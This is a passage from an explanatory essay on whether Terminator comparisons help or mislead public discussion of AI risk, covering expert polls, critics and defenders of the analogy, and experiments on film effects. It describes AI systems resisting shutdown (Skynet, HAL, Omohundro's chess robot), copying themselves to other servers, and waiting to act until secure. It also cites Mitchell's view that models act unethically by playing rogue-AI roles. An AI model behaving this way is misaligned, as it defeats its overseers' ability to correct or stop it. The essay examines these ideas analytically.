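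Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check, and checking them would at least show which forecasters understand how AI goes wrong. The next large batch of the tournament's forecasts is due to be checked in 2030.

### What kind of expert?

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They are well placed to judge what a system might be able to do and how its training could give it the wrong goal. Most have no special knowledge of how an army guards its launch codes, how a chip factory stays open or how quickly a government reacts to a warning. A full answer to the Terminator question requires all of this knowledge, and nobody is an expert in every area. A roboticist who finds the scenario absurd because robots can't repair themselves may be right about robots but know no more than anyone else about pandemics.

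The Slashdot reader gave the science fiction authors little weight because their "business is fantasy". That is too harsh on Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at a university. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if machines with greater than human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In late 2026 that still looks like a reasonable guess, whereas the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. But one good guess doesn't show that science fiction authors in general are good forecasters, because they have made many predictions and people mostly remember the ones that came close.

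Authors are good at thinking of possibilities that specialists overlook and following them through. That helps in deciding what to ask, but not much in estimating probabilities, and skill at storytelling can get in the way. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the combination can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion made the story easier to believe. A vivid account of a robot uprising can have the same effect, whether a novelist or an AI researcher wrote it.

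The experts' reasons matter as well as their answers. According to the Slashdot reader's brief summary, David Brin voted no because a robot takeover makes an uninteresting story. That is an expert opinion about fiction, and a takeover could happen even if it would make a dull story.

### Checks for reading a poll

- Find out how many people the pollsters invited, not only how many answered. If there is no such number, as with a magazine's panel or an open web poll, treat the percentages as a description of those particular people.
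- Read the exact question. It should specify an outcome and a date, as when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity. "Could Skynet become a reality?" does neither.
- Look for an "if", such as the assumption that machines will one day do everything better than people.
- Check whether the figure is a probability that people gave or the share of people who gave some answer. If it is an average, check whether it is a mean or a median.
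- See whether the same people, or similar ones, answered another version of the question. If the two results are far apart, neither deserves much precision.
- Note the month as well as the year. A forecast about AI and mathematics from July 2026 was badly out of date by December.
- Ask who paid, and what the respondents know about the part of the story they are judging.

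## Does the Terminator comparison help or mislead?

Many people who fear advanced AI dislike comparisons to *The Terminator*, and so do many who think the fear comes from films. Both groups complain that the film makes people picture the wrong danger: a machine that becomes conscious and hates them, a metal soldier with a gun, or something so far off that nobody needs to act.

### Critics who fear AI and critics who don't

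In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* to Kelsey Piper, a journalist who took AI risk seriously, and asked her whether it was for real. She replied that films in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone who thinks of them will find the idea ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained in 2018 that journalists insisted on putting a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI risk. The blogger skluug cited both remarks and disagreed with them in a 2022 essay, "AI Risk Is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not".

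The science fiction author Ted Chiang objects to the fear as well as the film. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that has the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this sounds like a technology startup, which also tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. In his view, technologists have imagined "a devil in their own image". He used to find it odd that a machine could solve problems no human can but lack insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea. Then he realised that companies lack insight too, because capitalism doesn't reward the people in charge for using it.

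The story may well appeal to people in Silicon Valley because of its resemblance to startups, but that doesn't make the fear unjustified. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis suggests another reason why a machine might not change course. It could think hard about its plan and still approve of it, because it would judge the plan by how many strawberries it produced. Chiang's comparison with companies also gives some support to the people he is criticising. If companies pursue growth regardless of the harm, even though the people running them are capable of insight, then the idea of a powerful system with a harmful goal seems less strange.

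Chiang considered the theory that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from what they do with users' data, but he didn't believe it. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, who on that theory had a good reason to sound the alarm, was fairly complacent about AI. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, does blame the industry for imposing the story. AI companies do repeat it, but Omohundro and Bostrom published their arguments years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

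Popular Science compares mentioning Skynet in articles about real technology to bringing up King Arthur's possible return in an article on British national security. Its main example of fiction misleading a clever person is a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking warned about AI. The magazine says he wrote it because of *Transcendence*, a new film at the time. But Hawking had three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The film gave them an occasion to write, but Russell's worries about AI are unlikely to have come from it.

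The same essay quotes Daniel H. Wilson, the roboticist who voted no in the 2009 poll. Wilson said that a typical AI, such as one that decides when a car should brake, has very few inputs and outputs, and that a system able to hold a conversation would be "overkill for any problem". This argument has aged badly, since companies now sell conversational systems for a wide range of problems. His other objection has held up better. Different people build AIs in different ways for different jobs, so there is no obvious reason why they would all join the same uprising.

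Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that metaphors like the Terminator misdirect public concern and get in the way of good laws. An example appears in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026). After reports that a program called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, a Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived and had a pleasant name. But Lavender did not rebel. Officers say they approved the strikes, and calling the program Skynet draws attention away from the officers.

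The name can also lead people to confuse autonomous weapons with AI that resists its makers. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem that weapons might be able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. Such a weapon could work exactly as its owner intended, so someone who associates "Terminator" only with rebellion may miss Selva's point. A treaty on autonomous weapons, meanwhile, would do little about an AI that resists its makers.

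### The case for the comparison

According to skluug, who admits to having no relevant expertise, the argument for taking AI risk seriously needs only two claims: that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that this AI may not share their goals. The same two claims make stories about rogue AI believable. If an expert says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the expert is being evasive.

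skluug also points out that Piper's objection gets the films wrong, since Skynet never expresses any hatred. In *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), Yglesias agrees and notices that the first two films give slightly different motives. In the 1984 film, Skynet has the job of dealing with threats and decides that all people are threats, which looks like a badly specified goal. In *Terminator 2*, its operators really are a threat, because they are trying to switch it off. That is closer to Omohundro's chess robot, which resists because it can't win any games while unplugged.

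Skynet is an imperfect match for the chess robot because nobody in the films explains what it wants to achieve by surviving. A viewer could reasonably conclude that it values survival for its own sake, the kind of built-in instinct that Zador and LeCun saw no reason to expect. HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a clearer example. It turns on the crew because they discuss disconnecting it, which it believes would endanger the mission.

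Some rejections of the Terminator comparison have been less accurate than the comparison itself. In the Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", Dylan Matthews described a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean influence over people through persuasion, but Christiano later explained that he meant it more broadly and that controlling the military was a central example.

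Yglesias likes the films partly for their politics. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet. *Terminator 3* reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias finds this realistic, because armies that fear falling behind their rivals will keep doing the research. He concludes that people need to learn how to build a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop trying to build it, and the films don't settle which side is right.

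He also thought it telling that AI researchers who *weren't* worried disliked the films. That is a weak argument, because an inaccurate film can annoy experts of any opinion.

Yglesias suggests that a safety researcher, asked by a stranger whether the job is about something like *The Terminator*, could answer "Basically!" and then immediately explain that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns. Even a supporter of the comparison wants to correct it. That is easy in conversation, but a photograph of a metal skull above a news article comes without the correction.

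Popular films may have helped with another danger, asteroids and comets hitting Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, says that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* attracted a lot of attention just as asteroid research was winning political support. But a comet had hit Jupiter in 1994, four years before either film, so it is hard to tell how much the films contributed. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

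### Which parts of the films match?

| In the films | In the serious arguments | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The military trusts Skynet's maker after its unmanned bombers achieve a perfect record | People give AI more control as it proves useful | Good |
| Military rivalry keeps the research going | Competition makes companies and governments less cautious | Good |
| Skynet fights back when its operators try to switch it off | Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid shutdown | Good, if Skynet has a further goal |
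| Skynet has no central computer to unplug | An AI might copy itself to other servers | Good |
| Skynet becomes self-aware | A machine could be dangerous without consciousness | Poor |
| It attacks almost at once | A capable AI would do better to wait until it was secure | Poor |
| It starts a nuclear war | The war would destroy factories and power stations the AI needs | Poor |
| It builds soldiers that look human | Robots would matter mainly as workers | Poor |
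| Humans fight back and win | A superintelligence might leave people no chance of winning | Poor |
| It sends a killer back in time | Nothing similar | None |

The comparison mostly holds for how people lose control of Skynet, but not for how Skynet then uses its power. The films spend very little time on the loss of control, which makes them less helpful for explaining AI risk. Yglesias, who has seen each of the first two films dozens of times, suspects that someone who saw them once, twenty years ago, mainly remembers Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights.

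Some of the differences between the film and the serious arguments make the film less frightening. Skynet never does anything especially clever during its war, and skluug suspects the filmmakers needed a fairly even fight to have a plot. A real superintelligence might be "worse than Terminator".

### What do such films do to public opinion?

Critics and supporters of the comparison both assume that films change what people think about AI. Experiments have found surprisingly little sign of this.

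The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinion on autonomous weapons in "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?" (2018). They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, to remind them of killer robots. The reminder had no significant effect on opinion overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change how many people supported a ban.

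People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted fans were even more opposed if they answered the film questions first. The first finding doesn't prove that the films caused the opposition, because people choose what to watch. The second is better evidence because the order of the questions was random, but it applies only to a small group. In their summary, Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong but don't give its size.

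Young and Carpenter found no overall effect, but they may have missed a modest one. With 500 people in each half, opposition could differ by about six percentage points by chance. Still, few people mentioned science fiction when asked to explain their fears in their own words. They had moral and tactical objections to machines that decide whom to kill. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that support rises when the question presents the weapons as more necessary. A military justification therefore seems to change people's opinions more than a frightening name does.

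A larger experiment used pictures from the films. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). Some saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film. Others saw the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking household robots, or no pictures. Some also read a sentence about AI's benefits, a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", or both. All participants then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

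The pictures made no significant difference by themselves and accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in support. The sentences had a small effect. People who read only the hopeful one averaged 2.59, compared with 2.41 for those who read only the warning, a standardised difference of 0.17. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence.

The pictures seemed to matter in combination with the text. Average support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri and read about the benefits. But these are the two most extreme of sixteen groups, each with only about 120 people, so chance probably exaggerates the gap. The two groups also differed in both text and pictures, so the gap can't be attributed to the pictures alone.

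These experiments test how a reminder affects people who already know the story. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent had seen none of several AI films. Someone who has known about the Terminator since childhood may hardly react to another picture of it, and a comparison group who had never heard of it would be hard to find.

Longer stories have affected people in experiments, though not always in the expected ways. The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or another film. Those who watched the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoids. In three experiments reported in *It’s the end of the world and they know it* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical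 political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. Neither study measured fear of an AI takeover.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half of them before ChatGPT came out and half afterwards. None studied science or technology, and 45 didn't like science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without prompting. For many, *The Terminator* was the first thing that came to mind when they imagined a bad future. One student said, "I haven’t seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

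They found it much harder to describe a good future, and several described only robots that do the housework. Few believed the films. The students typically thought that science fiction contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they placed its worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. This gives some support to the complaint that the comparison makes danger seem distant, even though the soldier in the 1984 film says the war is only "a few years from now". But 60 students in one city can't represent the public, and they might have put an uprising just as far off without the films.

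Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film. *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, a September 2026 opinion article from the R Street Institute, uses the film in its headline to play down warnings of extinction. But it later says that a report of 1,664 real incidents in which AI systems slipped out of control reads like the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware.

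Explaining AI plainly may do more good than arguing over the film. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) tested several definitions of AI. The two most effective helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to think of it as conscious. These definitions address the complaint about consciousness, but a person could accept either one and still worry about a pattern detector with the wrong goal.

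### From fiction to the laboratory

A film doesn't have to change public opinion to matter, because it may reach a few people who build weapons or decide how to use them. Singer didn't find the military's request for something like the Hunter-Killers silly, since he thought the design would be useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. The film had given the military an idea for a weapon, and its warning had apparently made less of an impression. (A request is not a weapon, though, and armies would have wanted armed robots without Cameron's help.)

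Singer's other example, H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, had a more complicated influence. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and worked out the following year how a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. He later said he kept his patent secret because Wells had shown him what it could lead to. Although he understood the warning, he helped persuade the American government to take an interest in an atomic bomb in 1939 because he was more afraid that Germany would build one first.

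*WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war, also seems to have made the world slightly safer. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David and asked his top general whether anyone could really do that. The general came back a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the next year. The film had this effect partly because it raised a question that an expert could investigate and answer within days.

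Fiction may now influence AI models too. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stone that models sometimes behave unethically because they have learned from stories about rogue AI and begin to play the part. She doubted that the people affected would care much whether a model was playing a part or felt threatened. Developers would have more reason to care, and they could test her explanation by training two otherwise identical models, one with such stories and one without, and comparing how they respond to a shutdown.
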